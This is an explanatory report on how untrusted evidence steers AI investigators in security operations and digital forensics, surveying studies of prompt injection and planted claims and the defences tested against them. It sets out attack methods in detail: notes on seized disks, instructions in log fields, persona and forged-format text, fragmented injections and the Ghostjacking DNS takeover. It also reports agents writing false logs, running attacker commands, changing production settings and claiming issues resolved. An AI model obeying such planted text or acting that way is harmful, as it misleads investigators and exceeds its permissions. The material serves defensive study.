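# Keeping untrusted evidence from steering AI investigators

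## AI investigators and the two ways evidence can steer them

An AI investigator is a language-model agent that examines evidence such as files, logs or security alerts, and reports or acts on what it finds. Companies run these agents in their security operations centres, where staff watch networks for break-ins, and police forces and prosecutors have begun to use them on digital evidence. Unlike in most uses of language models, the person under investigation wrote much of the material or had the chance to tamper with it, and wants the agent to reach the wrong answer. An assistant that summarises web pages can skip a suspicious page, but an investigator has to read suspicious material closely because it is usually what the investigator is looking for.

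### The agent and its loop

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The most text it can take in at once is called its context window, and any information about a particular case must be in that window for the model to use it. Developers turn a model into an agent by running it within ordinary software and giving it tools, which are functions the model can call by writing a request in a set format. For example, it can request a search of the firewall log for an address, read a file, or close an alert.

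The software first puts the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the task into the model's context window. The model then writes either a final answer or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it and appends the result to the text, and the model rereads the whole text before writing again. This repeats until the model produces an answer or the software stops it. After a few dozen rounds, the developer's instructions may be only a page or two at the top of a very long document, most of which came from the evidence.

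Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a commercial example. The agent first assesses an alert and its metadata, and stops there if the risk looks low. Otherwise it checks file fingerprints and internet addresses against Google's threat intelligence, and works out which process on the machine started which. It then makes a new plan, runs more tools, and plans again based on the results. An investigation takes one minute on average and twenty at most. Evidence affects which steps the agent takes as well as its verdict. Text that makes the agent initially assess an alert as low risk also prevents the later, more thorough steps.

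### Where these agents work

Security teams adopted AI investigators because they had far more alerts than people. A survey by Dropzone AI, a vendor in this market, found that teams never investigate or validate 55% of their alerts, and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every one. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reported that 39% of the survey's respondents used AI for autonomous investigations. A vendor's survey probably overstates demand, but the large suppliers' products suggest the same trend.

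According to Microsoft's documentation, its Security Alert Triage Agent starts automatically when a relevant alert arrives. It marks alerts it considers false alarms as false positives and resolves them, and it leaves the incident open for an analyst if it decides the threat is real. The agent is generally available for emails that users report as phishing, while its handling of identity and cloud alerts is in preview. Microsoft says one customer, St. Luke's University Health Network, saves nearly 200 hours a month by letting the agent handle thousands of false phishing alerts. Analysts see the alerts it resolved only if they look for them, so an attacker benefits if the agent mistakes a real attack for a false alarm.

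Google's agent had investigated more than five million alerts by June 2026 and cuts a typical half-hour analysis to a minute, according to *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026). These are the company's figures, and TechInformed pointed out that the announcement gave no false-positive rates. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains how the agent's verdict and its confidence score can also determine the next steps of a playbook, a prepared sequence of automated responses.

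In digital forensics, Cellebrite launched Genesis, an agent for public safety agencies, in June 2026. By August, its users included police departments, prosecutors' offices and correctional facilities, according to a Cellebrite press release published in Police Magazine as *Cellebrite Genesis for Enterprise Now Generally Available* (2026). According to Forensic Focus' *Agentic AI For Digital Investigations* (2026), investigators ask Genesis questions about their evidence, the tool can decode raw databases, and examiners stay in control.

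How much harm a misled agent can do depends mostly on its permissions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) describes forensic roles ranging from a front end that only translates an examiner's request into commands for existing tools to an autonomous agent that plans and carries out a whole analysis. A model with read-only access can at worst be wrong about the case, but one that can write files or reach the network can also affect the examiner's own systems.

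### One channel for instructions and data

Security engineers have met a version of this problem before. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces many familiar vulnerabilities to the mixing of data with commands. The textbook case is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever the visitor typed into an SQL query. If the visitor types a name, the database looks it up. If the visitor types a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then some SQL of their own, the database may run that SQL, because it receives only the finished query, with nothing to mark which part the programmer wrote.

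Parametrised queries prevent this by keeping the programmer's query separate from the visitor's text. The query has a placeholder for the name, and the query alone determines which operation the database performs. The database treats the visitor's text only as a value for the placeholder, so the text cannot change the operation.

Prompt injection, named after SQL injection, is text in material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. AI investigators are exposed to the indirect kind, where the text arrives in the evidence rather than from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. David C thinks the shared name is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect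 a similar fix. SQL queries can use placeholders to keep data separate from commands, but a language model has no equivalent. It receives instructions, question and evidence as one sequence of tokens and processes them all the same way, by predicting the next token.

Developers label the parts of that sequence as user text or tool output, but the labels are just more tokens in the same sequence, and the model has learned only imperfectly to give them weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that the representation depends on how a passage sounds rather than its label. A command in a web page works because it sounds like a user. Planting forged passages in the style of the model's own reasoning raised the attack's success rate against frontier models from near zero to 60%.

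Developers partly protect models by training them to rank instructions above data, running detectors over incoming text, or marking untrusted passages more conspicuously. Breitinger and colleagues describe one marking scheme that cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%, though its designers warned that an attacker who knows a fixed scheme can forge the marks. Even a rate below 2% leaves a weakness, because an intruder can easily write a thousand log lines, varying the wording in each, to deliberately search for one that works.

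In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security foundation OWASP, still described prompt injection as unsolved. According to an account of Fogel's talk, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), a successful attack could now do more harm because an agent with tools can turn a bad answer into a chain of real actions.

### Obeying the evidence and believing it

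Even if a defence equivalent to the parametrised query stopped models from ever following instructions in a log file, the file could still contain lies. A parametrised query prevents a database from running a submitted address as a command, but it doesn't check whether the address is correct.

Evidence can steer an investigator wrongly in two ways. A planted instruction is text in evidence that tells the reader to do something, and it succeeds when the reader obeys. A planted claim is false text, such as a doctored timestamp or an invented chat, that somebody wants the reader to believe, and it contains no instruction. Human detectives have always had to deal with planted claims, but nobody had to worry that they would carry out instructions they found in the evidence.

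A defence against one kind of steering may not work against the other. Breitinger and colleagues observe that a detector that looks for instructions misses a planted claim, because the claim contains no instruction. They also cite an experiment by Thornton in which comments asserting that the code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. This is only mild reassurance for investigators, because a code reviewer can compare the comment with the code, while an investigator often has nothing to check a claim against.

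The wording of a text does not settle whether a reader will treat it as a claim or an instruction. For example, a note might state that examiners have already found a certain file irrelevant. The note contains no command, and a human examiner would treat it as a claim to check. A model may instead treat it as an order to leave the file out, and nobody can fully predict whether it will. A filter that removed every imperative sentence from the evidence would not remove this note.

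*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guiding rule: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action, meaning a step with harmful effects outside the analysis. The rule is demanding but clear for an assistant that reads email. It conflicts with an investigator's job, because closing an alert is a consequential action and the evidence is supposed to decide whether to take it. An agent whose verdict no log entry could change would be secure but useless. The designer wants the agent to treat a log entry as evidence, weighted by who could have written it, and never as an order.

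### Two older problems

Forensic scientists have long had to manage similar influences on human examiners. One is contextual bias, in which surrounding information or expectations affect how an examiner reads evidence. For example, a fingerprint examiner might hear that the suspect has confessed before comparing two prints. Even if the confession is true, it has no bearing on whether the ridges match, but it may tip the examiner towards seeing a match in a blurred print. Information is task-relevant if the examiner needs it to answer the question, and the confession is not task-relevant because it only suggests an answer. This bias can occur without anyone lying and without the examiner noticing.

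The other is contamination, in which material from outside the events under investigation gets into the evidence. If a technician's DNA gets onto a swab, the laboratory may analyse the swab flawlessly and still identify someone who was never at the scene. Studying the result will not reveal the mistake, because the result is correct for what was on the swab. Investigators therefore keep a chain of custody, a record of where each item of evidence came from and who has handled it. An AI investigator's notes can also be contaminated. If an agent saves text from one case in a store that it consults in later ones, something a suspect wrote can turn up in an unrelated investigation with nothing to show its origin.

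### An intrusion at a web server

For example, a company's monitoring software might raise an alert that someone may have placed a web shell, a small program for running commands remotely, on the company's public web server. An AI investigator then investigates. It can search the server's log, list the files and running processes, look up internet addresses, and close the alert.

For each request, the log records the time, the sender's address, the page requested, and a field in which the visitor's software identifies itself. The server copies that last field exactly as it arrives, so a visitor can put any text there. The attacker has used it to insert a claim that this activity was an authorised security test and an instruction to close the alert.

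Something close to this has already appeared in malicious software. Koi, a security firm, found a package in npm, the public registry of JavaScript code, containing a line that the program never runs. The line was an instruction for any AI reading the code to disregard what it knew, along with a claim that the code was legitimate and tested. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of this line. The package had been in the registry since February 2024 and had been downloaded 18,988 times when The Hacker News (2025) reported on it.

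In the web-server case, the agent may obey the instruction and close the alert without looking further. Or it may ignore the instruction but believe the claim, and close the alert with a reasoned explanation. Even a perfect protection against instructions would not prevent the second outcome, which an analyst skimming the explanation might find more convincing than the first. The claim can also influence the agent less directly. After seeing a mention of an authorised test, the agent may read each suspicious command as part of that test, much as the fingerprint examiner read the blurred print. And if it copies the words "authorised test" into its case summary, a colleague or another agent may later mistake them for the company's own finding.

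Discarding the line would be a mistake too. It is a genuine record of a request, and its time and address may help to reconstruct the break-in. The claim might be true, since companies do hire people to attack their servers. The investigator can't tell from the log whether it is, because anyone who can visit the website can write in the log. It could check the claim against a register of authorised tests, if the company keeps one that visitors can't write in.

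## Notes planted on a seized disk

The attacker in the web-server example could write in only one field of one log, but someone whose laptop the police seize may have had years to write on it and could have left text for whatever software later examines it. Anti-forensics, which means tampering with one's own devices to frustrate an investigation, includes wiping or encrypting files, changing timestamps and planting false documents. These methods target the data, the forensic software or the examiner's judgement. A language model gives the suspect another target because it may follow instructions in the text it reads.

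Breitinger and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They built disk images (complete copies of a disk's contents) containing made-up evidence and plain-text notes meant for an AI agent, then had an agent investigate.

### The examiner's set-up

The researchers loaded each image into Autopsy, a forensic program that indexes a disk and lets an examiner search it. A whole disk is far too big for a model's context window, so the agent retrieves one piece at a time through a connector built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Such connectors are already available to examiners. Cyber Triage, for example, offers one in *How to Let AI Access Your DFIR and SOC Investigation Data* that opens Autopsy cases to Claude Desktop and similar programs.

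The connector in the experiment gave the agent 18 read-only tools, so the agent could search for files and read them but couldn't change anything in the case. The model ran on the examiner's workstation in LM Studio, a program for running open models locally. Every live run in the paper used gemma-4-12b, a small open model from Google.

In one demonstration the researchers also attached a tool that could write files within a single folder, and in another they attached one that could fetch pages over the network. Breitinger and colleagues think a real examiner might well attach both, because Autopsy's connector has no way to save the agent's findings and an agent might need to look up documentation on the laboratory's internal web server. By default, LM Studio asks the examiner to approve every tool call, but the examiner can allow them all with one click.

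The team assumed that the suspect expected an AI agent to examine the disk, and that the examiner would read the agent's answer without closely checking the files behind it. They counted an error as a successful attack unless the model gave a warning specific enough to lead the examiner to the error.

A suspect could prepare for this without access to the investigation. A forensic product comes with the same prompts and workflow for every customer, so a suspect who guesses which product the police use can study it at home and adjust the notes until they work. The suspect also has to guess the version, since the prompts probably change with each release.

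### A photograph, an error log and a web request

The first disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses, standing in for incriminating pictures, and a planted note made to look like the output of an image classifier. The note contained a claim that the animals were triceratopses and an instruction to disregard the rhinoceros label. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model answered no. It explained that the two files had once carried that label, but that an automated analysis had since identified the animals as triceratopses.

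The answer named the note, so a careful examiner could have followed it up. Gemma-4-12b can interpret images, but the connector returns every file as text, so the model never received the photographs and had no way to check the note. It had only an earlier label and the note correcting that label, so believing the correction was a fairly reasonable mistake.

In the second demonstration, the notes told the agent to record, before reporting any findings, that the disk image was corrupt and that nobody should rely on its data. A suspect can't know in advance which folders the examiner's agent will be able to write to, so the notes left the agent to find out. It listed the folders it could access, searched them, and wrote the false report into the examiner's workspace. A colleague who later opened that folder would find what looked like an error log from the laboratory's own software, with nothing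 to show that it came from the suspect.

The third note told the agent to register its review by fetching a web address before giving its final answer. The agent did so, sending a request to a server the researchers controlled. If a suspect had controlled the server, the request would have revealed that someone was examining the disk. Breitinger and colleagues treat this as a new aim for anti-forensics, because a suspect who no longer has the device can cause actions on the investigators' own network, rather than only influence their conclusions with false documents.

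Before making the request, the model wrote in its reasoning that the note might be an attack, but it complied anyway. Although this was one run of one small model, it shows that a model can suspect an attack and still go along with it. A defence that depends on the model noticing the attack would have failed here.

### How often planted text works

Each demonstration was a single live run, so the three show that such attacks are possible but give little evidence of how often they succeed. In wider testing, all three attacks also worked on gemma-4-26b. The false label worked on ministral-3-8B, and the other two attacks worked on qwen3.8-27b and gpt-oss-20b. These models are all small enough to run on a workstation, and the team did not test the larger commercial ones.

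Many attempts failed because the agent never opened the note. When models did read it, some treated it as untrusted, and the larger ones were deceived less often. Breitinger and colleagues suggest that the attack works only on a narrow range of models, because weak ones never get as far as the note and strong ones recognise the deception. It is unclear whether the attack will stop working as models improve. Better models should be harder to deceive, but they will also read more of the disk, and the third demonstration suggests that recognising a deceptive note is sometimes not enough to resist it.

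In a controlled experiment, Kim, Kim and Min (2026) wrote 300 synthetic messages of the kind an examiner finds on a phone, and made 9,000 variants with planted instructions. An analyser based on GPT-4o, by now an old model, gave each message a suspicion label, a risk level and an issue type. Its suspicion labels were almost perfect on the clean messages, but on the altered ones it gave the label the attacker wanted 31.3% of the time. Planted text made an innocent message look suspicious in 54.1% of cases and a suspicious message look innocent in 8.5%, so with this model, at least, the attack would work better for framing somebody else than for hiding guilt. A prompt describing the evidence as untrusted data cut the overall success rate to 0.6%.

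The most encouraging result concerns text that mostly makes claims. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested eight models on 100 short programs, each with one known security flaw. The models reviewed each program without comments and with misleading ones, such as claims that a security team had already audited the code or that another safeguard made it safe. None of the models showed a statistically significant change in how many flaws it caught. With Llama 3.3, 12 flaws went from caught to missed when the comments were added, and 11 went from missed to caught. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 95% of the flaws without the comments and 94% with them. More elaborate deceptions, such as forged sign-offs with named reviewers, did no better on a subset of 30 programs.

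These models could check the comments against the code, whereas gemma-4-12b never saw its photographs. Thornton also wrote the comments once, without adjusting them to the model under attack.

An attacker who does adjust them gets very different results. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, adapted their comments to each of four AI flaw detectors and overturned more than 90% of the correct verdicts on every one. Their detectors ran on small or older models, so the two studies do not flatly contradict each other. The successful comments typically attributed the code's safety to something outside the code, which the detector could not verify. The same was true of the rhinoceroses, and it will often be true on a seized disk. Planted claims may be a more durable problem than planted instructions. When Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested Gemini 4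 on simulated security alerts, fixed planted instructions had no effect, but plausible cover stories made the model dismiss about one in six of the attacks it would otherwise have kept open.

### Five techniques

To see where planted notes fit among older tricks, Breitinger and colleagues ask what the suspect could do to a piece of evidence at each step of an examination. They identify five techniques.

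The crudest technique is to destroy the evidence. The suspect wipes it before anyone examines it, or sets the device to erase itself after several wrong passwords. This works the same way regardless of who or what would have read the evidence.

Hiding leaves the evidence on the disk but keeps a reader from finding it. Encryption hides it from any reader without the key. A suspect can also hide a document from a text-only model by saving it as a picture.

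With obstruction, the reader finds the evidence but can't process all of it. Traditionally this meant a file that crashed or overloaded the forensic software. A suspect can also give a language model more material than fits in its context window, and models get worse at recalling details in long texts even before that limit. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception*, a study of AI tools looking for malicious code, found that detection fell to between 12% and 18% for files over three megabytes, regardless of their comments, and that file size hindered detection more than deceptive comments did.

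Modification, which includes planting false claims, means altering or inventing content so that someone reading it normally reaches a wrong conclusion. A suspect might change the GPS coordinates stored in a photograph, or leave a genuine receipt where it will suggest a false alibi. A model that can process images could compare the coordinates with the scene in the photograph, which examiners don't routinely do. The attack succeeds if the model detects a mismatch but accepts the coordinates without reporting the mismatch.

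Injection is content that acts on whatever reads it. Planted instructions are the new form, but an older one, which predates language models, is a file that exploits a bug in the program that opens it. In 2021, Moxie Marlinspike of the messaging service Signal described vulnerabilities to such files in Cellebrite's forensic software.

The same text can fall under more than one of these headings, because the label depends on the reader. Suppose a suspect adds white text to a white PDF page, and the text tells an AI agent that the file is irrelevant. This is injection for the model, which reads the extracted text, and hiding for the examiner, who sees a blank space. Even when both can read the text, a person may take it as a claim while a model takes it as an order, so a defender can't be sure from the text which countermeasure to use.

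### The perception gap

The white text works because the examiner and the model get different content from the same file, which Breitinger and colleagues call a perception gap. They distinguish three readers: conventional forensic tools, the human examiner and the model. They classify each manipulation separately for each reader. A manipulation is visible if the reader would spot it during ordinary work, and hidden if the reader takes in the material but can't detect the manipulation from that material alone. Material is unreachable if the reader can't process it at all.

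Their table of examples assumes a basic workflow in which the tools extract text and metadata but do not recognise text in pictures. The examiner looks at documents as they appear on screen, and the model receives only text.

An attacker can hide an instruction in a PDF by making the text white. Text extraction ignores colour, so the model still receives the instruction and may obey it, while the examiner, who would object, doesn't see it. People already use the trick outside criminal investigations. Search Engine Journal reported on a legal filing with instructions scattered through it in tiny white type, telling any AI model that processed the document to produce text agreeing with the filing.

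An examiner can read text saved as a picture at a glance, but the tools and a text-only model cannot read it. If a suspect keeps accounts as photographs of handwritten pages, the agent may report that it found no accounts, and an examiner who has not considered what the agent can read may conclude that none exist.

Both results depend on the workflow. Adding text recognition would make the photographed pages readable to the model, and an examiner who read Autopsy's extracted text instead of opening the PDF would see the white text. A laboratory therefore has to check its own combination of tools for differences between what the examiner sees and what the model sees. In the rhinoceros case, both could see the note, but only the examiner could see what was in the photographs.

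### Why human review may miss the error

Even a conscientious examiner reviewing the agent's work can miss text that the agent reads but a person can't see. If the agent bases a conclusion on a PDF containing white text on a white background, the examiner may open the file and see an innocent document. Looking more closely won't reveal the text, so someone has to compare the PDF with other evidence or run a tool that shows what is hidden.

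Examiners may also not look. Automation bias is people's habit of relying on a machine's answer and checking it less carefully than they would check their own. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss things the machine did not point out. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied it in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better overall.

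A related study, *Automation*, compared performance on the same events with and without an aid. It traced the missed events to the presence of the aid and ruled out general complacency as the cause. The aid modestly improved performance on the events where it made no error, which is presumably why people keep using such aids.

These were students, but wrong AI suggestions can mislead professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among very experienced ones.

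Breitinger and colleagues did not test examiners, so their work does not show how strong the bias is in a forensic laboratory. Their scoring took the bias into account, so a vague hedge from the model did not count as a warning. Missed events are the errors that help a suspect who wants evidence overlooked. If the agent reports that there are no rhinoceroses, the examiner has no particular reason to open the two photographs.

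### Mitigations

SOLVE-IT, a knowledge base of forensic techniques, already listed 34 weaknesses of using AI prompts to question case data, but none involved evidence prepared to manipulate the agent. Breitinger and colleagues contributed four that did, along with several possible mitigations.

Most of the mitigations restrict what the agent can do. Disconnecting the workstation from the network, as many laboratories already do, would block the web request. If the agent must reach a local service such as a licence server, a firewall can allow only that connection. The developers of Autopsy's connector could add a tool that saves notes only to a subfolder of the case and limits their size, so that examiners don't need to attach a general file-writing tool. Examiners can also deny the agent permission to overwrite files.

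None of these measures would have prevented the false conclusion in the rhinoceros case, because the agent needed only read access to reach it and can't do the job with less. Asking the examiner to approve each tool call would not have helped either. It is also a weak safeguard against the other two attacks, because people tire of approving requests and can allow them all with one click.

Yusuke Nakajima, an incident responder at the Japanese company NTT DATA, found the same limit in a more powerful agent. *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima's 2026 talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, describes attacks on an agent connected to Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from an organisation's computers and can run commands on them. Text planted in ordinary system records made the agent hide malicious activity, cast suspicion on a harmless task, or use Velociraptor for the attacker,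 for example to break into another machine. Giving the agent an investigator's permissions instead of an administrator's prevented the harmful commands but did not stop the agent from hiding evidence or misleading the analyst.

The form of the examiner's request also made a difference. Nakajima ran 800 trials of the hiding attack on four models, using four versions of the request. When the request specified a strict output format, the attack succeeded in 12% of trials on one model and never on the other three. With looser requests, it succeeded in up to 100%. Nakajima attributes the lower rates to the fixed format and objectives, but the strict request also told the agent step by step what to look for, which may explain part of the difference. A fixed format can keep an agent on task, but it doesn't prevent a wrong verdict. Kim's analyser also had a small set of labels to fill in, and it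 still gave the attacker's label in nearly a third of cases.

Breitinger and colleagues tested only one of the mitigations they propose for their own attacks, and it is aimed at persuasion. They gave two models a tool that delivered the actual pixels of the photographs. It worked for one of them, Gemma-4-12b, which reversed its answer and pointed out that the note contradicted the images. The tool put the model in roughly the position of Thornton's code reviewers, who could compare the planted claim with the thing it described. Often there is no such picture to consult. If a planted chat log records a meeting between two people on a Tuesday, an agent needs some other record of that day to check the claim.

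A laboratory can also test its own agent before each case by planting a harmless instruction and seeing whether the agent follows it. This would catch a combination of model, prompt and tools that is highly vulnerable to planted instructions. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because whether an agent follows an instruction depends heavily on the exact wording, and the suspect will have used different wording.

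Breitinger and colleagues advise examiners to treat whatever the agent reports as a hypothesis to verify. An examiner can check a report of two triceratopses by opening two files, but checking a report that a disk contains nothing of interest would require searching the disk again.

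## Instructions hidden in security logs

An attacker who hides instructions in network traffic can be more confident that an AI investigator will read them than a suspect who plants notes on a laptop. Companies log what outsiders send to their servers, and their AI investigators read those logs. The suspect has to hope that the police will examine the laptop with an AI agent and that the agent will open the right file.

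### How outsiders write in a log

Logs are useful to analysts because they record word for word what a visitor sent. A web server records the address of each page a visitor requests and the user agent, the self-identification field that the attacker used in the web-server example. A login service records the username somebody tried, even if no such user exists. When a program crashes, it often writes an error message containing the input that caused the crash. An outsider chooses all of this text without needing an account or password.

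A firewall that blocks a suspicious request normally still logs its text, since the security team wants to know what attackers are trying. The company could clean up the text before storing it, but analysts often need the exact wording to recognise an attack.

Tenable, a security company, demonstrated the problem in 2025 on Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains log entries to Google's cloud customers. Its researchers put text meant for the model in the user agent of a web request. When a customer asked about the log entry, the model received that text as part of the question, and its reply could steer the customer to a phishing page. The customer would see the planted text only after opening the details of the prompt. Google fixed the flaw, according to *Read Between The Logs*, a summary of a talk by Tenable's Liv Matan. According to LevelBlue, the security firm that reported a similar attack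 through Windows event logs, Microsoft decided that the issue didn't meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

Planted text can only work if the model reads it. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes a small test in which an AI tool searched a security log and summarised the entries it found. The planted text worked in 16.1% of 2,250 runs on five open models, and never when the search missed the planted entry. An intruder can make the search more likely to find the text by putting it in a request that is itself an attack, because investigators look for such requests.

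### What kind of text works

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) compared different kinds of planted text. For each of three tasks, they generated 200 log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection or password guessing and 80 were harmless. They planted text in one field of each malicious entry, always a field that an outsider could write in. The model, gpt-4o-mini, had to classify the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. It had no tools, so the worst it could do was mislead an analyst.

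They tried four kinds of text. A direct override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and call the entry harmless. A persona attack poses as a message from someone in authority, such as the security team's administrator, who claims to have already cleared the entry. A forged format imitates the structure around the log, with a false end-of-entry marker followed by what looks like a finished verdict. The last kind is an override made to look like encoded data.

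They tested each of these with no defence and then with three defences. One put tags around every field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. Another added a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases. A third kept the tags but forced the output into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prepared sentences. Three tasks, four attacks and four levels of defence made 48 combinations.

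Direct overrides never made the model classify a malicious entry as harmless, even with no defence, and they succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. Text that looked like encoded data had no effect on any task. This result also serves as a rough control, because it shows that the model could recognise the logged attacks with irrelevant text attached. Persona attacks and forged formats were much more successful, and the table gives the percentage of malicious entries on which they worked.

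| Defence | Classification, persona | Classification, forged format | Summary, persona | Summary, forged format | Recommendation, persona | Recommendation, forged format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 17 | 49 | 96 | 34 | 39 |
| Tags and warning | 15 | 17 | 44 | 75 | 11 | 37 |
| Tags and filter | 22 | 22 | 35 | 27 | 21 | 8 |
| Tags and fixed output | 33 | 16 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 10 |

The persona attack plants a claim that somebody has approved the log entry, along with an instruction to mark the entry accordingly. Pandey and Bhujang think the model still detected the signs of an attack but gave them less weight because of the supposed approval. If so, training the model not to follow instructions in log entries would remove only part of the effect.

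Summaries were the most vulnerable to hidden instructions. Classifying an entry takes one decision, whereas summarising it also involves choosing what to mention and how strongly to put it. Most of the misleading summaries left the attack out or played it down, and few explicitly called the entry harmless, so software that scanned for wrong verdicts would have missed nearly all of them. An analyst who reads summaries instead of the logs would probably miss them too.

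The fixed output form lowered the overall average, but persona attacks on the classifier succeeded more than twice as often with it as with tags and a warning alone. With 120 malicious entries in each condition, the margin of error is about seven to nine percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the restriction applies only after the model has read the planted text, so it can't stop the text from influencing the choice of label. This explains why a fixed form might not help, but it doesn't really explain why persona attacks would succeed more often.

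Across all the attacks and tasks, the average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the best one. These averages make the model look more secure than it is, with or without the defence, because half of the attacks hardly worked even on the undefended model. The best defence still let through between 10% and 38% of the attacks that used personas or forged formats.

GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and the study's results give another reason not to generalise from it. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, calibrated to earlier research, which predicted that direct overrides would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the real rate was zero. Developers had evidently trained against the best-known attack by then, and they may since have done the same for the persona attack.

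A larger study, *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), found higher attack success rates. It tested three commercial models on a purpose-built set of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. The planted text was meant to conceal activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Without special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Input filters, a more careful prompt and output checks together cut that rate by about 90%, to 8.4%.

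Karanjai and colleagues also split planted text into fragments and spread them over several log entries. A filter that checks entries one at a time detects nothing suspicious, but the model reads the entries together and can reassemble the message. The attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. It exploits the model's ability to connect scattered entries, which is a large part of why models are useful for investigating intrusions.

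### Agents that can run commands

A misleading summary does harm through the analyst who reads it, but the agents tested in *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) could do harm directly. They debugged problems in Amazon's cloud and could read logs and run commands, although the test software intercepted every command before it took effect. Of the 42 logs and error reports in the test, 32 contained a planted command and ten were harmless controls. The planted commands would have given someone wider permissions, sent data out, changed settings, or downloaded and run a program. Shah gave each item to eight models five times, so each model faced 160 attacks.

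Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command exactly as written in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o in just over half, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Six of the eight models, all but the two Claude models, ran an attacker's program at least once.

As in Pandey and Bhujang's study, a plausible order worked better than an obvious one. GPT-4o resisted all five times when a log entry announced a system override, but obeyed all five times when another entry presented the planted command as the fix prescribed by a numbered company procedure. The procedure didn't exist, but real logs and incident reports contain notes like this, and a debugging agent is supposed to act on them.

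Recognising an attack did not always protect the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted text in 72% of trials, but in 19% of trials it ran a dangerous command it had come up with itself. It ran none on the harmless controls, so the planted text probably influenced it indirectly. The results don't support the same conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran dangerous commands slightly more often on the controls than under attack. In another trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed that a command was suspicious, removed the web address the command would have sent data to, and ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system.

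Shah found that telling the agents to report their findings and not carry out any fixes helped a great deal. Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, but every other model did so in less than 2%. The instruction made the user's order conflict openly with the attacker's, and most models followed the user. This suits an agent that only writes reports. It is less useful for one that a company bought to close alerts by itself, and it doesn't make the report more accurate.

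In August 2026, researchers from Tenet, an Israeli security start-up, presented a set of attacks they call Ghostjacking at the DEF CON hacking conference. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes one against users of Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic. The attacker sends a malicious request containing instructions, and Cloudflare's firewall blocks it and logs it word for word. When an analyst later asks an AI agent to review the event, the agent follows the instructions in the log entry and changes the organisation's DNS settings so that its web address leads to the attacker's server. The agent then reports that it has resolved the issue.

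Tenet said the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The firewall had blocked every request, but the attacker still took over the domain because the agent had permission to change the settings. The attacker never needs to contact the agent. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains that the attacker only has to plant the entry and wait for somebody to ask for a review.

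In another demonstration, the target was Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software and has its own AI agent for diagnosing them. The agent read a report containing a fake fix, presented the fix as its own recommendation and passed it to a coding agent. The coding agent trusted Sentry's agent and ran the attacker's code. Nothing in the recommendation showed that the fix came from an outsider.

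Tenet sells protection against misbehaving agents and reported the success rate itself, so it had good reason to choose a striking case. The attack otherwise fits Shah's results, but Claude models resisted most of Shah's planted commands, which seems to conflict with Tenet's success. Tenet's method may explain some of the difference. It had one AI agent write the attack and try it on another, and each refusal revealed something about the wording the target would accept. Shah used the same fixed entries for every model.

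### Telling the model to ignore instructions

The easiest defence is to tell the model to treat log entries as evidence and never obey them. Pandey and Bhujang's tags and warning are a basic version of this, and their results show that it helps but has limits.

Spotlighting makes the boundary between trusted and untrusted text clearer to the model. The software can put special delimiters around the evidence or mark it throughout, for instance by replacing every space with an unusual character, and the prompt explains the marks. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the evidence, so that the last instruction the model reads comes from the user. Neither technique requires changing the model, and a company can add them to an existing product in an afternoon.

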